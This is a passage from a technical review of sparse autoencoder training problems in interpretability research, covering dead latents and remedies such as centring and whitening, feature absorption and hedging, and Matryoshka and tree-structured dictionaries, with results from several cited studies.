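### How well the prediction holds

Neither formula has fitted parameters, but on artificial activations with a chosen $\gamma$, the ReLU formula closely matched the measured death rates, and the TopK formula did so for $\gamma$ above about 3. Simon and colleagues then tested the predictions on real activations from 454 layers of 19 models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would mean that ranking the layers by $\gamma$ gave the same order as ranking them by death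 rate.

The predicted percentages can still be inaccurate even when the ordering is good. The derivation assumes signals follow a normal distribution, but some layers produce extreme signals more often than a normal distribution would. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal for a typical random direction was 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3. Such extremes occasionally activate a latent that the formula counts as dead. In some layers of ESM3 and of a related model, ESM2, the measured rate of death by ReLU was 5–15% lower than predicted.

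Measurements of $\gamma$ can be too low when activations vary a lot in length from token to token, because the long ones inflate $\sigma$. On the vision model DINOv3-7B, this reversed the relationship, so layers with a higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead latents. Simon and colleagues avoid this by normalising each activation before they compute $\gamma$, although they train the dictionaries on the original activations.

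### Why training repairs the damage slowly

The formulas describe a dictionary before training, and many dead latents recover during training. The dictionaries in these experiments subtract a learned vector $b$ from every activation before encoding it, so every shift would disappear if $b$ reached $\mu$. But $b$ starts at zero, and Simon and colleagues found that it approaches $\mu$ very slowly when $\gamma$ is high.

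On artificial activations with $\gamma$ = 20, latents that were dead by TopK mostly revived within about 200,000 training steps. The latents that had been in the top $K$ on every token first learned to reconstruct $\mu$, and then their values fell, which let others in. Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, as $b$ approached $\mu$. With $b$ held fixed, latents dead by TopK still revived on almost the same schedule, but those dead by ReLU never did.

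At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, $b$ reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ = 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% by then, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

Part of the reason is that an encoder weight multiplies its input, so when the input is large, a small change in the weight has a much larger effect than the same change in $b$. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct $\mu$ long before $b$ does, which leaves little error to correct $b$. When only $b$ was trained, it reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps, but when the latents were trained too, it reached only 87% after a million.

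AlphaFold3's average activation has a length of about 80,000 in 384 dimensions, so each entry of $b$ would have to reach about 4,000 even if that length were spread evenly. With Adam and a steady gradient, 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would move each entry by only about 100. In practice, $b$ had captured less than 0.3% of $\mu$ after 100,000 steps on AlphaFold3, a layer of ESM3 and a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

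This also explains why AuxK, the extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, helps on some models and not on others. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. Its main benefit is to prevent new deaths. When the winning latents' values fall and places open up in the top $K$, some latents drop below zero and get stuck there. Without AuxK, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recovery at $\gamma$ = 20 and nearly all of it at $\gamma$ = 30. AuxK prevented almost all of them up to $\gamma$ = 20 but failed from about $\gamma$ = 25. At high $\gamma$, most of the latents below zero had been there from the start, so AuxK couldn't revive them.

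Ghost gradients can in principle reach every dead latent, but the exponential they use has a slope of only about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients didn't fix the problem in their tests either.

### Starting from the centre

Mean-centring remedies this by setting $b$ to the centre of the activations before training starts. This brings every shift close to zero and adds no compute when the dictionary runs. Centring cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, around 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. AuxK reduced that share to about 25%, and centring kept it near zero throughout training.

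Centring also improved what the dictionaries found. On artificial data with $\gamma$ = 40, the average cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest latent rose from 0.38 to 0.97. For ESM3, the researchers used 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted a concept as captured if some latent detected it with an F1 above 0.7:

| Width | Concepts captured, uncentred | Concepts captured, centred |
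|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. Some of this advantage probably comes from having more live latents. In another test by Simon and colleagues, an uncentred ESM3 dictionary with 8,192 latents had only about 1,400 live ones. The concept counts are also weak evidence of how much of ESM3's biological knowledge the dictionaries cover, because the researchers chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 on the basis that earlier work on ESM2 had detected them at least moderately well. Even so, the largest centred dictionary missed 60 of them.

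Researchers had centred activations before, but inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues started $b$ at the centre of the activations, Anthropic dropped this step in its April 2024 recipe, and Gao and colleagues centred their data without testing the effect. Centring makes little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low, so researchers who worked only on such models had little reason to notice that it mattered. In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic deals with the shift indirectly, through the choice of initial biases.

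The choice of centre can matter too. On four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations pull the average far from where most activations lie. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents started out dead without centring, 89% with the average subtracted, and none with the geometric median subtracted. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A few extreme tokens hardly move it, so Simon and colleagues recommend it as the default.

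Latents that are active at the start of training can still die later. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centred ReLU dictionary began with no dead latents, but a very strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents during training. *Aligned Training* (2026) addresses such deaths by constraining how the weights can change. It reports that about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU dictionaries with about 4,000 latents, and almost none were dead with the constraint. Those experiments used Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, so they don't show whether the method would work on a model like AlphaFold3.

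### Activations that use only some of their dimensions

Even when the average is zero, activations may vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations at a site really use. They subtract the average and find the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $s_k$, which is proportional to the standard deviation along it. The effective rank is

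$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If activations vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If the standard deviations are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 2.2.

In GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, while the effective rank of MLP outputs and the residual stream was usually around 90%. Measuring the effect on predictions gave a similar contrast. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output were enough to recover 99% of the loss caused by deleting it. The MLP output needed 95% of its directions and the residual stream 97%.

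The pattern has exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3 4B, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output (990 versus 1,122). The same was true of Qwen3 8B on computer code.

Wang and colleagues trace the low rank of attention outputs largely to the last matrix in the attention block, which maps the combined results of several parallel heads into the residual stream. Different heads write to overlapping directions, and the matrix shrinks some directions much more than others.

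Sites with a low effective rank tend to have more dead latents. The table gives results for TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions:

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 26% |
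| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, yet 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, both at an L0 of 32. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Their dictionaries start with all biases at zero, so a large average activation may account for some of the deaths.

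Width also matters. At layer 15 of the residual stream with an L0 of 32, the share of dead latents rose from 27% to 61% as width grew from 16,384 to 65,536. Simon and colleagues used 8,192 latents for most of their tests on real models, so their success on language models at that width doesn't explain why so many latents were dead in the much wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Starting latents where the activations are

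Unequal competition between latents is a likely cause. Suppose centred activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A latent that points along the strong direction often has a pre-activation of 10 or 20, while one along the weak direction rarely gets above 3. If many latents lie near the strong direction or its opposite, they fill the top $K$ on nearly every token, and the latents along the weak direction never fire.

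Wang and colleagues counter this with active subspace initialisation, which takes three steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations, subtract the average and find the strongest principal directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 768 of 4,096.
2. Start the decoder columns in random directions, then project each one onto the space spanned by these principal directions.
3. Start the encoder as the decoder's transpose.

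The method changes only the starting point, so latents can still move out of this space during training. The researchers tested it on the attention output of layer 15 with 32,768 latents and $K$ = 50. An ordinary TopK dictionary had about 16,100 dead latents, or 49%. AuxK reduced this to 55, and the new starting point reduced it to 4. The new starting point also gave the lowest reconstruction error of the three. Projecting onto a random space of the same size made results worse, so the benefit came from choosing the directions that the activations use.

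In the ordinary dictionary with a million latents, 87% were dead. The new starting point alone left more dead latents than AuxK did but gave better reconstruction, which suggests that many of the latents AuxK revived contributed little. The researchers got the death rate below 1% by also replacing Adam with SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and running averages only on steps where the latent has a gradient. This avoids ordinary Adam's delayed updates, which can kill latents that rarely fire.

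The latents gained this way seem to be of ordinary quality. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each of two dictionaries, 31 from the dictionary with the new starting point had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 from the ordinary dictionary.

A dictionary that starts in the strongest directions could miss features in the others. The reconstruction error in the little-used directions was almost the same for both dictionaries, and neither had many latents there. Those directions may still contain features, but any feature confined to them would be weak, and by the $p \cdot a^2$ argument an ordinary dictionary would be likely to leave it out too.

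The method helps little where activations already use most of their dimensions, as in the middle of Llama's residual stream. It also fails if training starts with a high L0 and lowers it gradually, because the latents drift out of the chosen space before L0 becomes low. This happened when Wang and colleagues combined it with Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, in which thousands of latents are active at the start.

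### When centring fails

Evo1, a model trained on DNA sequences, is the extreme case of uneven variation. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four principal directions account for 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead at the start without centring and 73% with it. About 58% were still dead after training. Active subspace initialisation didn't help at its usual settings, because a single direction still dominated the chosen subspace. It lowered the death rate only when the researchers kept one or two directions, which starts every latent on the same line or plane.

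Whitening did cut the initial share of dead latents on Evo1 to zero. It subtracts the average, rotates the activations so that the axes match the principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 10 and 1, an activation of (20, 1) becomes (2, 1), and both directions now have the same variance. With partial whitening, the initial share of dead latents fell steadily as the variances became more equal, reaching zero at about 60% of the full adjustment. This is direct evidence that uneven variance causes latents to start out dead, at least in Evo1.

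Simon and colleagues suggest whitening a layer when its effective rank is below about 2% of its dimensions, and otherwise only centring it. Eight of the 19 models had a worst layer below 2%. Centring left more than 20% of latents dead in five of them but less than 3% in the other three, so the threshold is cautious. The 2% isn't comparable with the 60% for attention outputs, because Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances rather than standard deviations. Their method gives the example with standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 an effective rank of 1.2 instead of 2.2.

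One drawback of whitening is that it gives low-variance directions the same importance as high-variance ones. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. For TopK dictionaries, the share of variance explained fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the single best latent at identifying a concept rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Results for ReLU dictionaries were similar. Scores on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept improved a lot for ReLU dictionaries but not significantly for TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that some of the low-variance directions may be noise, in which case whitening wastes part of the dictionary on them.

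Whitening's effect on reconstruction depends on the model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction holds nearly all the variance, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut the error outside that direction by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. The model still predicted text better from the whitened dictionary's reconstructions than from the ordinary one's. Removing only the dominant direction worked almost as well and also lowered the total error. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, whitening changed the error outside the dominant direction by less than 2%.

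## Why does one feature split into several latents or lose cases to another?

A latent can fire regularly and still cover only part of the feature it seems to represent. Templeton and colleagues found a single latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 1 million latents. They found two in its place in the dictionary with 4 million latents and eleven in the one with 34 million, each with a narrower meaning. Researchers call this splitting. In a related fault called absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover.

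### When a split loses the general concept

Some splits do little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to find, and anyone who wants "starts with L" can use them together.

A split does more damage if the general concept loses its latent. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for punctuation marks, and a larger one has only separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that the language model may use the general category in its computations, even though no latent in the larger dictionary represents it. The direction for "punctuation mark" remains only as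 a shared component of the three decoder columns. The usual scores don't show the loss because the reconstruction is as good as before.

Chanin and colleagues count the pieces of a split feature by training a classifier that may use only $k$ latents and raising $k$ one at a time. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as another piece. For "starts with L", F1 jumped when they added the second latent, while for "starts with N" it hardly changed. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with a low L0.

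The San Francisco counts don't show whether the eleven latents together cover everything the original latent did or leave gaps.

### First letters as a test

To look for gaps in a latent's coverage, researchers need a feature whose cases they can list in full. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which Gemma 2 2B can name after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A word's spelling gives the correct answer, but it doesn't show whether that information is present in the activations the SAE takes as input. The researchers therefore trained linear probes for the 26 letters on the residual stream at the word's token, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. If a probe identifies a word's first letter correctly but the matching latent doesn't activate, the latent missed information that was available.

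For each letter, the latent tested was the one whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. These latents did not do as well as the probes in any Gemma Scope dictionary. At a low L0, they seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At a high L0, they missed few of the right words but fired on many of the wrong ones.

One latent in a layer 3 dictionary detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the first latent usually fires, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts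 with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To check that the model depends on this component, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column and repeated the test. The "short" latent had therefore taken over supplying the information that the word starts with S.

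### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure:

1. For each letter, find the latent or group of split latents that best detects it.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If a letter has more than 200, sample 200 of them.
3. On each of these words, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's choice of the correct letter.
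4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe identified correctly.

In an invented example, the probe identifies 1,000 words that start with S, and the general latent fires on 850 of them. If 60 of the 150 misses pass the test in step 4, the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The other 90 misses remain unexplained.

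The cosine threshold is lenient. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so step 4 relies mainly on the size of the effect. The measure is strict in other ways, because it ignores words where several latents share the absorbed feature and words where the general latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

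Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with width and sparsity but had no clear relation to layer. Bussmann and colleagues later applied the method to a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49, so the general latents lost about half of the words.

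The same thing happens with features based on meaning rather than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent.

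### Why training favours the gap

A small calculation shows why an SAE would learn this. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "short". Whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is too, so the activation is $s$ for most S-words and $s + t$ for "short".

If the two features have separate latents, both latents fire on "short" with a value of 1, so L0 is 2 and L1, the sum of latent values, is also 2. A single merged latent for "short" can instead have its decoder column along $s + t$. Scaled to length one, this column is $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, and a latent value of $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the activation exactly. This lowers L0 to 1 and L1 to about 1.41. The general latent must not fire on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice.

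Gradient descent can reach this solution gradually. Let $\delta$ measure how much of $s$ the "short" latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $s - \delta t$ | $s$ |
| "Short" latent | $t$ | $t + \delta s$ |

On an ordinary S-word, the general latent has a value of 1 and the other is silent, whatever $\delta$ is. On "short", their values are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

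$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the penalty multiplies each value by the length of the latent's decoder column, as Templeton and colleagues' loss does, the penalised sum on "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

| δ | General latent's value on "short" | L0 | Penalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.62 |
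| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The slope of this sum, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is always negative, so every step towards full absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a penalty that ignores column length, where the sum falls from 2 to 1.

TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees a place among the $K$ active latents. If $K$ were 1, the squared error on "short" would be 1 with separate latents and 0 with the merged latent.

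The proof compares only solutions of this one form, so it shows that a better solution than the clean dictionary exists, but not which solution training will find. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. The SAE learned all four perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still learned the other two correctly.

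Real features are less regular, and this can make absorption partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at about 0.2 instead of 1 when the specific feature was also present, and not at all if the general feature was weak. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present. A researcher who looks only at the examples that activate a latent most strongly would miss these effects.

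If specific latents cover every case of a general feature, the general latent no longer fires and the feature is completely split, as in the punctuation example.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature mixes in part of the other.

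Take a dictionary with a single latent and two features at right angles, a parent and a child that occurs only with the parent. The parent occurs alone on 30% of activations and with the child on another 10%. The latent uses the same direction of length one for its encoder row and its decoder column. If the direction is tilted from the parent towards the child by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error is

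$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

| Latent's direction | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the parent | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Tilted 17° towards the child | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The loss is lowest when the latent is tilted towards the child feature by an angle $\theta$, where $\tan 2\theta$ equals twice the probability of both features divided by the probability of the parent alone. Here that ratio is 2/3, so $\theta$ is about 17°. Tilting the latent adds a small error when the parent appears alone, which is common, and removes a much larger one when both features appear, which is rarer. Squared error penalises large errors heavily, so the tilted latent has the lower loss. In one of the trained examples, the parent appears alone 20% of the time and both features appear 5% of the time. For these probabilities, the formula gives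 a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent component, and in the trained latent it was about a quarter as large.

When the features formed a strict hierarchy, raising the sparsity penalty didn't prevent hedging, because a latent that mixes in part of the missing feature fires on the same activations as a pure one. A strong enough penalty did prevent hedging when the features merely tended to occur together. When they tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative component of the missing feature, and the penalty made no difference.

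Absorption and hedging have nearly opposite causes and effects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only some features |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, or close to it | Any correlation |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Child's direction in the general latent's encoder row | Negative | Positive if they occur together |
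| Gets worse with | Greater width | Smaller width |

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the directions that the new latents now represent. The researchers measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was very high for widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536. The researchers didn't test larger dictionaries, so they can't say whether hedging is still significant in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which have millions of latents.

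When a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192 latents, it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The theory would predict this kind of hierarchical pair.

### Setting L0 too low

Hedging can also occur in a wide dictionary if too few latents can fire at once. An SAE limited to 5 active latents can't give each of 11 active features its own latent, so it reconstructs its input better if each latent also carries some of the features that usually accompany its own. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with a 50-latent SAE on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, many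 latents were still correct.

The researchers also built a dictionary from the true feature directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary full of mixtures. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved the latents away from it, so the SAE hadn't simply failed to find the right features.

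Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. At a low L0, this comparison would rank a perfect dictionary below a corrupted one.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating a suitable L0 from the decoder. They take the dot product of many activations with all the decoder columns, sort the results, and pick a value around the middle of the ranking. If each latent stands for one feature, most columns have little to do with any given activation, so this value should be small. Columns that mix many features have larger dot products with unrelated activations. On the artificial data, the value was lowest at an L0 of 11.

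In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks also peaked at an L0 near 200. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The figure of 200 is a rough guide. In one Gemma layer, the measure was almost flat over a long range above 200, and its lowest point was somewhere in that range. The first-letter latents in *A is for Absorption* were most accurate at a much lower L0, around 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests the best firing threshold differs between latents. This may partly explain why JumpReLU held up much better than BatchTopK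 at a high L0.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the absorbed solution, the general latent's encoder row is $s - t$ but its decoder column is $s$. A tied SAE, which must use the same direction for both, can't represent this. In *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the first-letter study by some of the same researchers, tied SAEs avoided absorption in artificial data as long as they had at least as many latents as there were features. Given eight latents for four independent features, an ordinary SAE learned a useless latent for a combination of two features, while the tied SAE learned the four features and its other latents died.

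Tying the encoder and decoder weights did not prevent mixing when an SAE had fewer latents than there were features. In a test with 20 features and five latents, two of the features always occurred with a third that had no latent. Their latents each absorbed part of the third feature, plus a negative component of each other. Real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features, and tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of mixing.

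The researchers noticed that a mixed latent fires strongly on its main feature and weakly on the others. They added a loss that penalises a latent for any response below 70% of its recent maximum. This produced clean latents on artificial data, although in one case the SAE dropped the feature that contributed most to the error. They couldn't get the method to work well on language models, possibly because strong and weak responses are not clearly separated there.

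Bricken and colleagues found that separate encoder rows help keep similar latents from firing on one another's features. Tying the encoder weights to the decoder weights loses this benefit, even where tying works.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption through the loss, in which Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors of all the nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

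Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose the inner dictionary has the general "starts with S" latent and only the outer one has the specific "short" latent. If the general latent fires on "short", the inner dictionary misses only $t$, a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner dictionary misses $s + t$, a squared error of 2. The reconstruction error is now higher when the general latent doesn't fire, because the inner dictionary can't use the specific latent to supply $s$ instead.

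Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, starting at 2,048. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, but at larger L0 values their splice loss was comparable to that of the other designs. They were also better at removing one concept without affecting others. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their scores held steady or improved on nearly all measures, while the other designs often got worse.

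The absorption rate overstates the improvement because it doesn't measure hedging. The inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. *Broken Latents* had already warned of this after finding that even a dictionary with one latent mixes a parent with its children. A Matryoshka dictionary therefore partly trades absorption for hedging.

The two faults push the general latent's encoder row in opposite directions, so it may be possible to balance them. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner levels' losses smaller weights. In a test with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level almost cancelled both faults. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers made each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, probing and one of two tests of concept removal, and absorption stayed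 low. Results on the other removal test were better with larger weights, and the researchers couldn't explain the disagreement. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance every group of features.

The general latents can also change from one training run to the next, a weakness that Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) address in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. After each run, they rank the latents in the innermost dictionary by their estimated effect on the model's prediction loss. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect, freeze its encoder rows and retrain everything else from scratch. Seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B left a core of 197 latents that were selected in both of the last two rounds.

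New dictionaries built around this core had better absorption scores than standard Matryoshka ones, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 settings. The seven rounds take a lot of compute, though a researcher who already has the core can train a new dictionary with the usual amount. The frozen encoder rows fix the direction each core latent responds to, but its threshold and decoder column can still change between runs.

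### Tree-structured dictionaries

Matryoshka training encourages general latents to come first but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build these relations into the dictionary. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each one either to a parent in an earlier layer or to a root that is always on. A child can fire only if its parent does:

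$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "short" is a child of "starts with S", its latent can fire only when the parent latent does, so full absorption is impossible for that pair. Partial absorption is still possible because the parent only has to fire weakly. Each layer, together with the layers before it, must reconstruct the activation, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

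The right tree isn't known in advance, so the training procedure revises it as the SAE learns. At regular intervals, it moves any child that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens to a parent that fires often or leaves large errors.

Cao and colleagues compared SAE designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both were much better than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or TopK. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting.

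Cao and colleagues also tested whether the parent-child pairs made sense. Earlier work had often treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. By that standard, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to fire weakly on political words. They therefore also required the decoder columns of both latents to be among the five most similar to a probe trained to detect the child's cases. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that passed this test than the other designs did, though some of their assigned pairs still failed it.

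The main drawback of tree SAEs is that they have more dead latents than the other designs, even with the reassignments and a separate auxiliary loss for each layer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid rule that a child can't fire without its parent, and suggest replacing it with a softer one.

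## Do larger dictionaries or repeated training runs find what is missing?

Researchers can also look for missing features without changing a dictionary's design, by adding latents, repeating the training or using more text. Templeton and colleagues' wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, but they also split old latents into narrower ones, so only part of the extra width went to missing features. Leask and colleagues developed a test to distinguish latents for missing features from those that split old ones.

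### Moving latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

The test, called stitching, adds a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If it rises, the narrow dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice. For example, if the activation is (1, 1) and the narrow SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0), the squared error is 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) cuts the error to 0, while adding one that contributes (1, 0) changes the reconstruction to (2, 0) and raises the error to 2.

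Testing every combination of latents would take too long, but the decoder columns predict the result fairly well. On GPT-2, Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if its column has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the narrow dictionary, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For Gemma Scope, a threshold of 0.4 worked better.

Researchers trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest, 657 were novel, meaning they had no close match in the narrowest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its column has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the closest columns in the narrower dictionary. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The wider dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the narrower one's, so novel latents account for roughly half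 of the benefit of doubling the width.

The other half comes from replacing the narrow dictionary's remaining latents with their counterparts in the wide one. The replacements mostly restate the same information in a form that needs fewer active latents. By alternating the two steps, the researchers could turn the dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288, and the error fell on average along the way. The narrower dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and error was still falling at the last doubling, to 98,304 latents.

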